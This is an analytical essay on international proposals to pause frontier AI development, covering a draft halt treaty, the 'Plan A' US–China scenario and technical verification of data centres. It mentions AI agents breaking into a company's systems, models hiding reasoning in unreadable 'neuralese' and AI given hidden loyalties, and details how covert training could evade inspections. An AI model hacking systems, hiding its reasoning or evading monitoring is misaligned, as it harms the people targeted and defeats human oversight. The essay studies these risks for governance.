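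Many people will object to the surveillance even if it works. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computing, and Scher lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the possible misuses. To limit abuse, the group proposes narrow powers under international control. They also argue that the present course is worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence, and that America already keeps nuclear research secret and stations inspectors in power plants. These arguments have force for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone else would see a certain and immediate intrusion on scientists, justified by a speculative danger.

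An American ban would also face a legal challenge. The closest precedent is a doctrine that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In the best-known test of that doctrine, the government sued a magazine that wanted to describe the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. In the 2025 talk, Scher called the constitutional position ambiguous.

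### From a complaint to an attack

A country that suspects another of violating the treaty begins by filing a complaint. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to give an explanation. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and the accused country must open the suspected site within 24 hours. Each country can face up to 20 such inspections a year. If the council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, demand that the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the treaty calls Protective Actions.

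These actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, members should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attack must be proportionate and must end once the threat has gone, and the attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

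The same rules apply to countries outside the treaty, including any that have left it, so leaving gives no right to resume development. A member can withdraw with twelve months' notice, but during that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

The inspection procedure is weakest for China and America, where it matters most. The council acts by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Yet a single member may take Protective Actions on its own reading of the evidence, and the council reviews them only afterwards. If one power blocked an inspection, the other might have to choose between further sanctions and an attack based on intelligence it could not confirm. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by giving countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although Scher notes that nobody has yet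 requested one.

Scher and colleagues argue that states will consider force in any case, and that stating the threat openly improves deterrence and allows the treaty to restrain the use of force. They cite precedents including the cyber attack on Iran's nuclear centrifuges, the air strikes on Iranian sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. None of these attacks targeted a country with nuclear weapons, as a strike on China or America would. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from pursuing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

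Another difficulty is how quickly a violator could advance. A country that openly broke the treaty and seized a data centre with 100,000 H100s could match GPT-4's training compute in a little over two days, before its explanation was due. One run of that size would not produce superintelligence, but a large stock of working chips leaves other countries less time to respond. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, which could delay a violator by a decade or more, but decided the benefits of existing AI were worth the shorter warning. They mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let America and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

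### How the halt would start and end

The team does not expect governments to adopt all of this at once. It sketches six stages as a hypothetical example rather than a recommendation. America and China begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyber attacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. They then set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential lists of their data centres once a year and notify each other before major training runs. In the third stage they negotiate the limits and test verification methods, and in the fourth the treaty takes effect. The fifth stage is for solving alignment and the other problems that superintelligence would bring, and the sixth is for building superintelligence safely.

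A gradual start is more politically feasible, since arms-control agreements have usually grown gradually. But it also gives a government that expects inspectors time to hide chips, which Scher cited in his talk as a reason to act quickly.

The treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence. Before then, governments should have strong controls against misuse and a single, globally monitored project that proceeds with care. Leaders might also want answers to unemployment and the concentration of power. The treaty's articles contain no test for these conditions. They provide for a review conference every three years. The council would have to agree to any lasting increase in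 the limits, so either America or China could keep the halt going on its own.

The obvious objection is that the halt could last indefinitely while people go without the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough, and that leaders could end a longer halt early. Some researchers hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment work. Scher and colleagues call relying on this "an irresponsible gamble", because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be misaligned themselves. This is a good argument against fixing an end date in advance, but it leaves open what evidence should persuade a government to end the halt.

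The treaty would also make some of that evidence harder to obtain. Researchers could study the models that existed when the halt began and weaker new ones, but methods that work on these may fail on a superintelligence. Alignment research falls behind for a similar reason in the Centre for Future Generations' "Unstable Pause". The technical body could exempt larger training runs for safety evaluations, so researchers might be able to test their methods on gradually stronger systems. The draft does not specify how large those steps should be or which tests a system would have to pass before the next one.

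## Plan A: a US–China deal and a pause on training in 2029

*AI 2040: Plan A* describes a short pause in 2029, a slow restart, a second and longer pause, and superintelligence in 2040. By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked out how governments could stop AI development, but not how they would restart it. Thomas Larsen led the work on *Plan A*, with co-authors Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project.

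The AI Futures Project recommends the plan and predicts its effects, but doesn't predict that it will be adopted. The American decision to seek a deal is therefore an assumption, while the rapid economic growth of the 2030s is a forecast. Some events are harder to classify. For example, the governments in the story usually make wise decisions about which AI research to ban, and it isn't clear whether the project expects this or only hopes for it.

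The plan is meant to deal with five dangers, which Kokotajlo ranked in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He put losing control of AI first, followed by extreme concentration of power, a third world war, job losses, and terrorists with biological weapons.

| Date | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes an AI transparency act, but the race continues |
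| 2028 | AI dominates the US presidential election |
| 2029 | The US and China make a deal, and large-scale AI research stops for about six months |
| 2030 | Other countries have joined; without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived this year |
| Early 2030s | Companies train new models in monitored data centres, under a capability ceiling that rises in steps |
| About 2035 | AI matches top human experts, and a second pause begins |
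| 2040 | Governments hand some functions over to AI, and superintelligence follows |

The scenario's default date for superintelligence is 2030, partly because that was Larsen's median estimate. Kokotajlo expects faster progress. His median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox, so by his estimate there is about an even chance that a deal in 2029 would come too late to prevent that automation.

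### From the election to the deal

In the story, the reforms of 2027 are too modest to slow the companies down. By 2028, data centres cost twice as much as the US military budget, according to a summary by the company SmarterX. Several "Mythos moments", which Astral Codex Ten names after an Anthropic model, also convince the government that events are getting out of control. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, predicted in 2025 that AI hacking would frighten people before AI bioterrorism did. He reasoned that AI was improving especially fast at coding, that there are more hackers than would-be terrorists, and that hackers don't need laboratory supplies. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fit that prediction.

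The presidential candidates of 2028 debate five plans, labelled A, B, C, D and S. The unnamed winner carries out the plan he or she argued for, which in the main story is Plan A. Analysts still insist that China would gain a dangerous advantage if America slowed down alone, so the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI together.

China agrees because it has similar fears and is losing. In 2029 the United States has better models and many more chips, which would help it widen its lead, so an enforced tie would leave China better off.

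Under Plan A, hundreds of officials on each side would talk to one another continually, even after the two governments had signed a deal. Kokotajlo compares this to American–Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, when the two countries' staffs were in constant contact even though Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project.

He now has doubts about this part of the story, because nothing important happens in it until the deal with China. He told Lawfare that America should probably regulate its own companies first. Many Americans want regulation whatever China does, and China would be more likely to accept rules that America already followed. One such rule, which Rodriguez and Cox list among the group's proposals, would require companies to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research.

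Kokotajlo also thinks that slowing the United States would slow China, because much of China's progress builds on American progress. If so, the United States would risk less by acting alone than the scenario's analysts claim. A Chinese company might still catch up during an American halt, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects, because that is easier than taking the lead.

### What stops and who joins

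The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the first agreement as "a crude stopgap deal" that governments later develop into a robust system. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops training new models while the governments negotiate.

For about six months in 2029, the ban covers all AI research that needs large amounts of compute, including training runs and big experiments. People can keep using existing models. Inspectors need to know where the chips are and that nobody is training with them, but neither country has to show the other its algorithms. In this respect the pause resembles the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's halt, although it is far shorter and is meant to give governments time to prepare for a restart.

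Any country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain must eventually join the deal. Each government regulates its own companies, without a global regulator, and can see what the others are doing. The scenario calls this group of governments the Consortium. Countries other than America and China have some influence but, in Alexander's description, don't quite have a vote. In return for following the rules, they get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth.

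Alexander considers the participation of countries other than the US and China a nice gesture rather than a necessity, because he thinks none of them can do much with AI. That is hard to believe of Taiwan or the Netherlands, since the supply of advanced chips depends on both. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, expects such countries to bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and their share of the profits. He objects to the scenario's claim that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy".

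### Publishing the research

Companies resume training in public. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, divides data centres into two types. Inference data centres run approved models for customers, whose conversations are not published. Research data centres train new models, and American and Chinese auditors make sure the companies there log everything they do.

Nobody may read the contents of the sealed database, which holds the model weights and some of the training data. A second database holds the code, the instructions given to AI systems and their written reasoning. Anyone can request information from it, for example by asking an AI to search the records and report on a line of research. A copy of any information that leaves the data centre goes into a free public record. In practice, nearly all algorithms become public immediately. Members of the public can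 also rent compute in the research data centres and experiment on half-trained models with the same access as the companies' own researchers.

The weights stay secret because a thief could use them to speed up a covert project or to commit crimes. To make theft harder, the plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. That limit may not be enough by itself, because a thief using the whole channel could copy a one-terabyte model (a trillion weights at one byte each) in less than twelve days. Alexander writes that the theft would take decades, but that would require a model hundreds of times larger or a thief who could use only a small fraction of the channel. Preventing theft would depend largely on someone noticing it in the public record.

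The main argument in Plan A for publishing so much research is that governments will probably regulate AI badly. Officials will have to decide which abilities are too dangerous and which training methods to ban. At present, the only experts with the latest information work for the companies they would be regulating. If the research were public, academics, rival companies and independent groups could check claims that a model is safe. Many more researchers could also work on alignment using the newest models.

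Publication would also weaken the motive to race. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words, which helps people notice when a model is planning something harmful. Researchers could instead make models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read. Each company has a reason to investigate neuralese in case its rivals do. Under Plan A, companies would see at once if a rival tried it, and a company that tried it first would have to share any advantage it gained.

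A company could still profit from being the first to use a better method, even if its rivals copied it within months. Open publication can also speed up research, as it did after Google published the transformer. Plan A therefore relies on the Consortium to restrain algorithmic progress directly, with the change in incentives as a backup.

Companies and governments would also find it harder to give an AI hidden loyalties. Kokotajlo's example is a chatbot with 100 million American users that subtly promotes its owner's favourite candidate. If every step of its training were public, outsiders could trace how it acquired that bias. Judges and legislators could also see whether a regulator was treating companies fairly.

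The cost is that secret projects would learn from the published work. The authors compare three ways of handling research after training resumes, and give very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each:

| Approach | Who sees the research | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site; the public gets edited reports | About 47% |
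| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or communicate with the outside | About 14% |

If these figures are about right, filtering the research would prevent less than a third of the leakage, because people would carry ideas out in their heads. Only confining the researchers would make a large difference, and outsiders would then have to trust the auditors confined with them. The authors worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects, so they choose transparency. They acknowledge that they aren't security experts and that a company might avoid safety research if it couldn't hide embarrassing results. Governments that changed their minds could stop publishing new work but couldn't take back what they had already released.

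### Letting dozens of companies catch up

Publishing the algorithms would help weaker companies catch up, and slower progress would give them time to do it. The authors want dozens of companies around the world to reach the frontier. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that even several leading companies would be "a monopoly waiting to happen" if they were all in one country, because its government could take them over. He added that it is little comfort to India that a few Chinese companies are following the American ones.

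The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* also argues that competition could protect users. Customers who distrusted one company's AI could switch to another, so companies would have a reason to give users firm control over their AI systems. People whose government used AI for propaganda might be able to consult a foreign model. However, they could do so only if their government allowed it, and a government intent on propaganda would have good reason to block foreign AI.

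The policy also creates the danger that, if the deal collapsed after several years, many more companies and countries could race, with far more chips. Plan A would therefore make the new data centres easy to destroy.

### Plans B, C, D and S

Plan D, the default, is to race as fast as possible. In Plan C, American companies slow down for safety, but only by a few months, because they want to stay ahead of China. Kokotajlo puts their current lead at about six months. Plan B lets America slow down somewhat more by holding China back, with measures that range from strict export controls to cyber sabotage and missile strikes. Only Plans A and S require a deal with China. Plan S, short for "shut it all down," forbids large-scale AI research.

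The authors reject Plans B, C and D mainly because they don't think a few months would be enough to solve alignment, and because each of these plans leaves the most powerful AI in very few hands. Plan B also risks war.

The case for Plan S, a complete ban, is stronger. It is simpler to check because any large training run violates it. Nobody has to decide whether a proposed model is safe, and the permitted research doesn't keep producing new large-scale methods that covert projects could copy. People who believe that AI will probably escape human control may also doubt that governments could safely supervise AI systems that match the best human experts, which Plan A would require them to do.

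Plan S may also do the most to prevent governments from abusing AI. A commenter on *Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), an essay criticising Plan A, argues that any plan for supervising powerful AI can easily become one in which the supervisors keep the power for themselves, and that the governments carrying out the plan would prefer that version. The AI Futures Project replied that several governments sharing power would still be much less bad than a single global dictator, but conceded that Plan S might do better than Plan A at preventing such abuse.

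The main argument against Plan S is that it wouldn't last. Alexander expects a long halt to end because the countries fall out, a covert project succeeds after a decade or more, or better chips and algorithms eventually let someone train a dangerous model on university equipment. Meanwhile, people would remain exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help to prevent.

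Plan A is vulnerable to some of the same problems. According to Friedman, the scenario's own estimate is that its agreement has about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or being seriously weakened within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be a little over 6 per cent annually, and a 25-year halt under the same conditions would have about a one in five chance of surviving intact. Plan S might be sturdier because it would give governments less to argue about, but they would also give up far more economic growth and so have more reason to leave.

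Another alternative, which supporters call Plan A*, would let research continue but restrict the supply of chips far more heavily than Plan A, which permits an enormous expansion of data centres and depends on regulators to hold back algorithms. Plan A* would slow progress mainly by keeping chips scarce, so regulators wouldn't have to judge each new method. Kokotajlo guesses that AI research with a tenth of the compute would be about three times slower. One supporter thinks heavy restrictions could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. The scenario treats Plan A* as one of several plans that might be as good as Plan A.

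The drawback of Plan A* is that hidden chips matter more when legal ones are scarce. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would be 1 per cent the size of a legal stock of ten million, but 10 per cent the size of a legal stock of one million. The project raises a similar objection to the more drastic proposal of dismantling the chip factories and their machines.

### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

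Friedman thinks a shared fear of uncontrolled AI is not enough to make the deal workable, because America and China may still disagree about who should have the lead. Plan A attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But China would see a deal that kept America well ahead as an attempt to contain it.

Whether both governments could accept a deal depends on how dangerous they think the race is. Suppose Washington values winning at 100, equality with China at 60, and losing either the race or control of AI at 0. It should accept equality if it thinks its chance of winning safely is below 60 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people, so he would take the deal. A president who was confident of beating China and put the risk of losing control at 10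 per cent would refuse. Evidence that the risk was higher might change that president's mind. Better inspections wouldn't, which supports Friedman's point.

Friedman also criticizes Plan A for giving each country the other's strengths. In the scenario, the American government suddenly directs industry as China's does, and China becomes as open to auditors as America. China's government can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly, but it is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of work with military uses. America has strong courts and private expertise, but private companies own the laboratories, Congress controls spending, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent.

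Kokotajlo's second thoughts about domestic regulation partly address this charge as it applies to the United States. If Congress acted first, the president would already have some legal authority over the companies when talks with China began. The charge is harder to answer for China. Foreign inspectors and published records would reduce the need to trust China's own auditors, but the Communist Party would still have to let the inspectors in. Friedman thinks Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control.

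He would start with crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific dangers and limited inspections of civilian data centres, and treat Plan A as a distant possibility. These steps would be easier to negotiate, but if AI automates its own research by 2030, there may not be time to build an agreement gradually.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that a confident, rising China might not believe it needs an extraordinarily intrusive agreement to avoid defeat. It puts America's lead in AI at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. The AI Futures Project answered that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so if China caught up, America would become keener. That is plausible, but it also means that the two countries' interest in a deal may peak at different times.

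Another criticism, from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, is that the scenario reinforces a harmful story about a race with China, when neither country would win if both lost control of AI. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right, but that the scenario describes a race because policymakers in Washington already think in those terms.

### Disputes and privacy

*Is it Actually a Deal?* mainly criticizes Plan A as an incomplete agreement. The plan describes how governments would monitor each other's AI research and how each could destroy the other's computing power, but not how they would settle disputes without going that far.

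The essay takes its example from the scenario, in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI learn new skills while it works. The economic benefits could be huge, but inspectors test models before release, and those tests would mean little if a model could keep changing afterwards. Chinese regulators think the research is acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if America adopts one too.

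The critic objects that international agreements are supposed to replace this kind of contest. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute procedure so that the stronger country doesn't automatically get its way. Without such a procedure, governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy. The critic also doubts that the omission is accidental, because any procedure that suited America would tend not to suit China.

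The AI Futures Project replied that its members had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and thought even their loose arrangement would improve on the present situation. This answers the charge that Plan A would make things worse, but does little to address the critic's other point, that governments might refuse to sign. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty, by contrast, sets out procedures in detail, but America or China can block them.

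The critic also worries about surveillance, because inspectors would have physical access to most AI activity and the authors expect nearly the whole economy to run on AI. The plan guarantees that some AI services will keep no record of what customers ask, but only with weaker models and on no more than 100,000 H100-equivalent chips worldwide. Up to another 100 million chips could offer a partial guarantee, and up to 100 billion could run without any. If the world reached all three limits, about one chip in a million would have the full guarantee. The critic sees nothing to stop a government from dropping the full guarantee too.

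The AI Futures Project replied that Plans B, C and D would be worse for privacy because fewer companies would control the best AI and the public would know less about it. It added that Plan A would still work reasonably well if far more AI services kept no records and people could still publish new models for anyone to run on their own machines. Both changes would be useful, although publishing models would make it easier for terrorists to misuse AI. Another commenter pointed out that the US government can already, in theory, monitor conversations with AI on large commercial servers.

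### What the authors think will happen

The authors don't expect Plan A to happen. Friedman reports that their individual estimates of its probability ranged from 3 to 15 per cent, while Rodriguez and Cox give 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A or something like it. According to his interviewer at Lawfare, Kokotajlo raised his estimate from 15 to 18 per cent after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30 to 20 per cent.

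He also puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt Plan A. Together, his figures imply only about a 15 per cent chance that governments will adopt it and avoid catastrophe. He told Rodriguez he thinks alignment is probably solvable if they carry out the plan very well, but that overall he doesn't expect people to solve these problems in time.

Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo defended it in Axios' *First look*, saying it is still worth recommending "what would actually be good", even to people who probably won't listen.

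## Plan A: how each side would check the other's data centres

During the pause of 2029, people could keep using existing AI models, so data centres would keep running. Each government would need to know how many AI chips the other had, where they were, and whether anyone was secretly using them to train a new model. Plan A relies on records and auditors to count the chips. To check how the chips are used, it relies on equipment that records a data centre's network traffic and lets inspectors rerun a random sample of the work. The AI Futures Project describes these methods in two supplements, one on verification and one on covert projects, meaning AI development that a country hides from the other parties.

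### Counting the chips and moving them to whitesites

The two governments first declare their data centres. Each can check the other's declaration against the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and against what it sees from outside, since the largest sites are hard to hide. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips in this way. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, reports that about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare.

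Estimating how many chips inspectors haven't found depends on knowing how many the factories have made. TSMC sells to customers in many countries, and inspectors could compare its records with those of its customers. SMIC, the main Chinese manufacturer, would be harder to check, because the Chinese government could falsify both the factory's records and its customers' if it meant to cheat.

Owners would then move their chips to whitesites, Plan A's term for licensed data centres whose activity the other side can audit. American auditors at a Chinese whitesite would check that the monitoring equipment was in place and nobody had tampered with it, and Chinese auditors would do the same in America.

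New chips would go straight to whitesites. The two governments would order the few companies that design chips, such as Nvidia and Huawei, or make them, such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC, to supply only licensed customers. Auditors in the factories would check where each shipment went. Alexander considers this the easy part because a looser version of these controls already exists. Still, the United States would have to let Chinese officials help audit the supply of American-designed chips, which it now tries to keep out of China.

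### Recording the traffic

An auditor can count the chips in a whitesite without learning what they are computing. To find that out, Plan A calls for attaching devices called network taps to the cables that carry data in and out.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design that would put a tap on every wire carrying information between a group of AI chips and the outside world. The tap computes a hash of the passing data, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing even one character of the data produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.

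The foreign inspectors receive only the hashes, while the company that runs the data centre keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes and the company must produce the matching data for a confidential examination. If the company has altered or invented the data, the hash won't match. The company can't prepare just a few clean records for the inspectors, because it doesn't know which hashes they will pick.

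Fingerprinting gives inspectors reliable evidence of what data went in and out of a cluster, but someone still has to interpret it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, the April version of the paper, leaves two tasks to other methods: deciding whether the work was allowed and finding undeclared chips.

### Re-running a sample

Inspectors would repeat some of the chips' work to check that it was permitted. If a company claimed that some recorded traffic was a customer's question and a model's answer, the inspectors would load the approved model onto a separate computer, enter the same question and compare the answers. If the chips had really been training a new model, the company would struggle to find a question and an approved model that produced the recorded traffic.

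Repeating a model's output exactly is difficult. Models generate words partly at random, so the company must also record the random numbers used. Even then, chips may add up long lists of numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences can occasionally change a word. Engineers can make the chips calculate in a fixed order or design a test that tolerates small differences.

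Repeating everything would take as much computing power as the original work, so the inspectors take a random sample. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of a data centre's records come from forbidden work and the inspectors examine 3,000. Each record they pick has a 99.9 per cent chance of being permitted. The chance that all 3,000 are permitted is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation.

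The number of samples needed depends on how common violations are and hardly at all on how many records there are:

| Share of records that are violations | Samples needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | About 300 |
| 0.1 per cent | About 3,000 |
| 0.01 per cent | About 30,000 |
| 0.001 per cent | About 300,000 |

The example assumes that the taps recorded all the traffic, that the company could not predict which records the inspectors would pick, and that repeating a forbidden piece of work always exposes it. If repeating the work exposed only half of the violations, the chance of finding one with 3,000 samples would fall to about 78 per cent.

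Inspectors would also have to take samples often. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that 100,000 H100 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the training limit in its draft treaty, in three hours. If the chips produce records at a steady rate, a three-hour run would produce about 0.03 per cent of a year's records, and inspectors who took 3,000 samples spread over the year would have roughly a one in three chance of missing it. But three hours is an eighth of a day, so inspectors who took even 100 samples a day would almost certainly catch the run.

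A company that cheats a little every day is more likely to be caught as time goes on. *Fides*, an open-source program for testing such checks, includes a demonstration with simulated data in which a small amount of training is hidden in a device's ordinary work. One round of sampling has about a 46 per cent chance of catching it, and ten rounds have a chance of over 99.7 per cent.

### Equipment that neither side has to trust

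These checks are useful only if both governments trust the equipment. American inspectors would not trust a Chinese computer's reports, and a Chinese company would not want an American computer reading its data. A chip that both sides trusted would solve the problem, but nobody knows how to prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden flaw. Researchers have shown that a saboteur could alter the chemical treatment of the silicon during manufacture and leave almost no trace, even under an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

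*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, proposes replacing such a chip with devices supplied by each side. A passive optical splitter at the cable divides the light so that separate devices receive the same signal. The devices compute the hashes independently and compare the results, so neither side's device can report a false hash undetected. Both governments would need to trust only simple physical parts, such as the splitters, one-way data links and enclosures. These contain no software, and either side could dismantle one in a laboratory.

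When the inspectors choose a record, the company sends the original data to a sealed group of computers inside its own data centre. The inspectors can send in their choice over a one-way link, and the computers send back only a short result in a format agreed beforehand, so the data never leaves the site. The company also keeps old records for an agreed period so that inspectors can recheck them with better software. A cheat would have to fool both today's checks and any that inspectors might develop later.

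The draft relies on the fact that one clear failure would expose a government hiding a treaty violation, whereas an ordinary hacker can fail a thousand times before succeeding. Several imperfect checks may therefore be enough to deter cheating, as long as the penalty outweighs the likely gain. A government could still rehearse its methods in secret on a copy of the equipment, so the design also includes cameras, vetted guards and random physical inspections.

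False alarms are a serious problem for any such system. A hash might fail to match because someone cheated, because a cosmic ray changed a bit in a computer's memory, or because of a software error. If one honest record in 100,000 failed for an innocent reason, a data centre with 3,000 samples a day would have a false alarm about once a month, and a hundred such centres would have about three a day. Treating every alarm as a violation would soon make the agreement collapse, but excusing them all would let a cheat pass off violations as faults. The draft calls for long testing to learn what ordinary faults look like, and for an agreed procedure for investigating alarms that ends in a finding of either error or intent. It leaves the political part of that investigation unresolved, which critics also consider Plan A's weakest point.

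The draft's target is to keep the cost of monitoring below 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent. According to the interview with Kokotajlo, the initial equipment for Plan A would cost less than ten billion dollars, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. These figures suggest that Plan A could meet the stricter target.

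### Questions for the plan's authors

In the summer of 2026 a self-described non-expert published a detailed assessment of Plan A's verification methods, and one of the plan's authors replied to each question. The reviewer asked whether the methods could slow forbidden training at a monitored site a thousandfold without adding much to the cost of permitted work. The target is based on the plan's most optimistic estimate, in which only 0.1 per cent of the world's computing power escapes monitoring. Beyond a thousandfold slowdown, a cheat would do better to use the unmonitored chips, so stricter checks on the monitored ones would do little to prevent cheating.

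The reviewer's main question was how repeating a computation would reveal that it was training, since a company could also repeat training exactly. The author replied that inspectors would accept only programs and models on an approved list, so they would only need to check that the program was on it. This is a good answer for a pause, when the models are fixed and the list can be short, but it will be harder to apply once companies resume training and keep changing their code. A list of finished models will not help much if models learn continually while they work, as the Chinese company's model might in the scenario's 2031.

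The slowdown from making computations exactly repeatable looks manageable. The reviewer expected that forcing chips to calculate in a fixed order would slow them down, and the author agreed that this deserved more study. Another participant reported that two AI companies already train models this way. DeepSeek described the slowdown as minimal, and Thinking Machines put it at 5 per cent. Inspectors would also need computing power of their own, but they could limit this by repeating only a sample of computations. If they had 1 per cent of a data centre's computing power and each repetition took ten times as much as the original, they could repeat one computation in a thousand. A company could then run, on average, about a thousand forbidden computations before inspectors caught one. That would be harmless if each computation were small, so the rules would also have to limit the size of each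 computation.

Confidentiality is harder. The author confirmed that only the inspectors need to trust the computer that repeats the work, but the company has to let this foreign machine read its models and its customers' messages. Engineers could restrict the machine's connection to the outside to about a thousand bits per second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take 250 years to leak, but a clever training method or a politician's private conversation is much smaller and could leak in minutes. The author acknowledged the problem and said it was less serious in the standard version of Plan A, which makes nearly all algorithms public anyway. Publishing algorithms doesn't protect customers' conversations, though, which are supposed to stay private.

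Alternatively, the company could own the computer that repeats the work and show the inspectors only hashes and sizes. Reuter and colleagues have proposed rules for this, under which any answer should be reproducible from a fixed model with a small amount of input and computing power. A large training run would exceed these limits a million times or more, according to one member of the group. The Plan A author found this promising but did not see how inspectors would know that the company was using an approved model.

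Another alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data. Researchers usually dismiss these proofs as too slow, and in the reviewer's small tests a proof took over a million times as long as the computation. But the company would have to prove only a random sample. With 0.1 per cent of its computing power, it could prove one token (a word or part of a word) in a billion.

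The Plan A author admitted overlooking this, but then heard from experts that a proof might also have to cover all the preceding text, which could make it about 10,000 times slower again. The reviewer disagreed. The reviewer also found that the original assessment was mistaken, and that a company could smuggle out tens of terabytes, rather than a few gigabytes, before it should expect to be caught. The reviewer thought that was still tolerable, but it is enough for ten or more copies of a one-terabyte model. Some earlier proof systems have also contained errors that let people prove false statements.

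### Limiting connections and wiping memory

Plan A has two other safeguards that don't require anyone to read a company's data. The first is to slow the connections between racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. Racks that are training a model together must constantly exchange large updates, usually over a separate, very fast network. A rack answering questions mostly sends and receives text. The plan would remove the fast network from data centres that are supposed to run only finished models.

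The reviewer pointed out that the remaining network might be only about four times slower, according to rough estimates from ChatGPT, so inspectors would have to limit that too. At ten megabytes a second, a rack could still handle text, but it would need more than a day to send one full update for a model with a trillion weights. Some training methods exchange compressed updates only occasionally, and the reviewer calculated that these might reduce the slowdown to about tenfold, far short of the thousandfold target. That figure is very uncertain because it extrapolates from a much smaller model trained on 20 groups of chips. The author replied that incoming data would also need a limit, and agreed that video made any limit harder to set because it involves far more data than text.

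The second safeguard is to wipe each rack's memory regularly and reload an approved model. A forbidden training run would then lose any progress that had not already been sent elsewhere. Inspectors would already be checking everything that left the rack, but the author told the reviewer that wiping was a second line of defence in case a little information escaped through an unmonitored channel.

*Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, reports early tests of this idea. The inspectors make the computer fill its whole memory with numbers that they can predict, then ask for the numbers at random locations. The computer must answer faster than it could recalculate them, so it can pass only by storing them, which leaves no room for anything else. Based on small tests, Amodo estimates that wiping one tray of modern AI chips would take about 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours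 if the tray includes disks. The Plan A author suggested keeping the disks outside the racks. The reviewer read Amodo's results as leaving over 100 terabytes unwiped, but the firm expects to reduce that to less than a gigabyte.

### Chips that stay hidden

None of this equipment can detect a data centre that inspectors don't know about. If governments find 98.5 per cent of the chips, a country could still use the other 1.5 per cent for a covert project. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to produce an AI that could rapidly improve itself and give its owner a decisive advantage.

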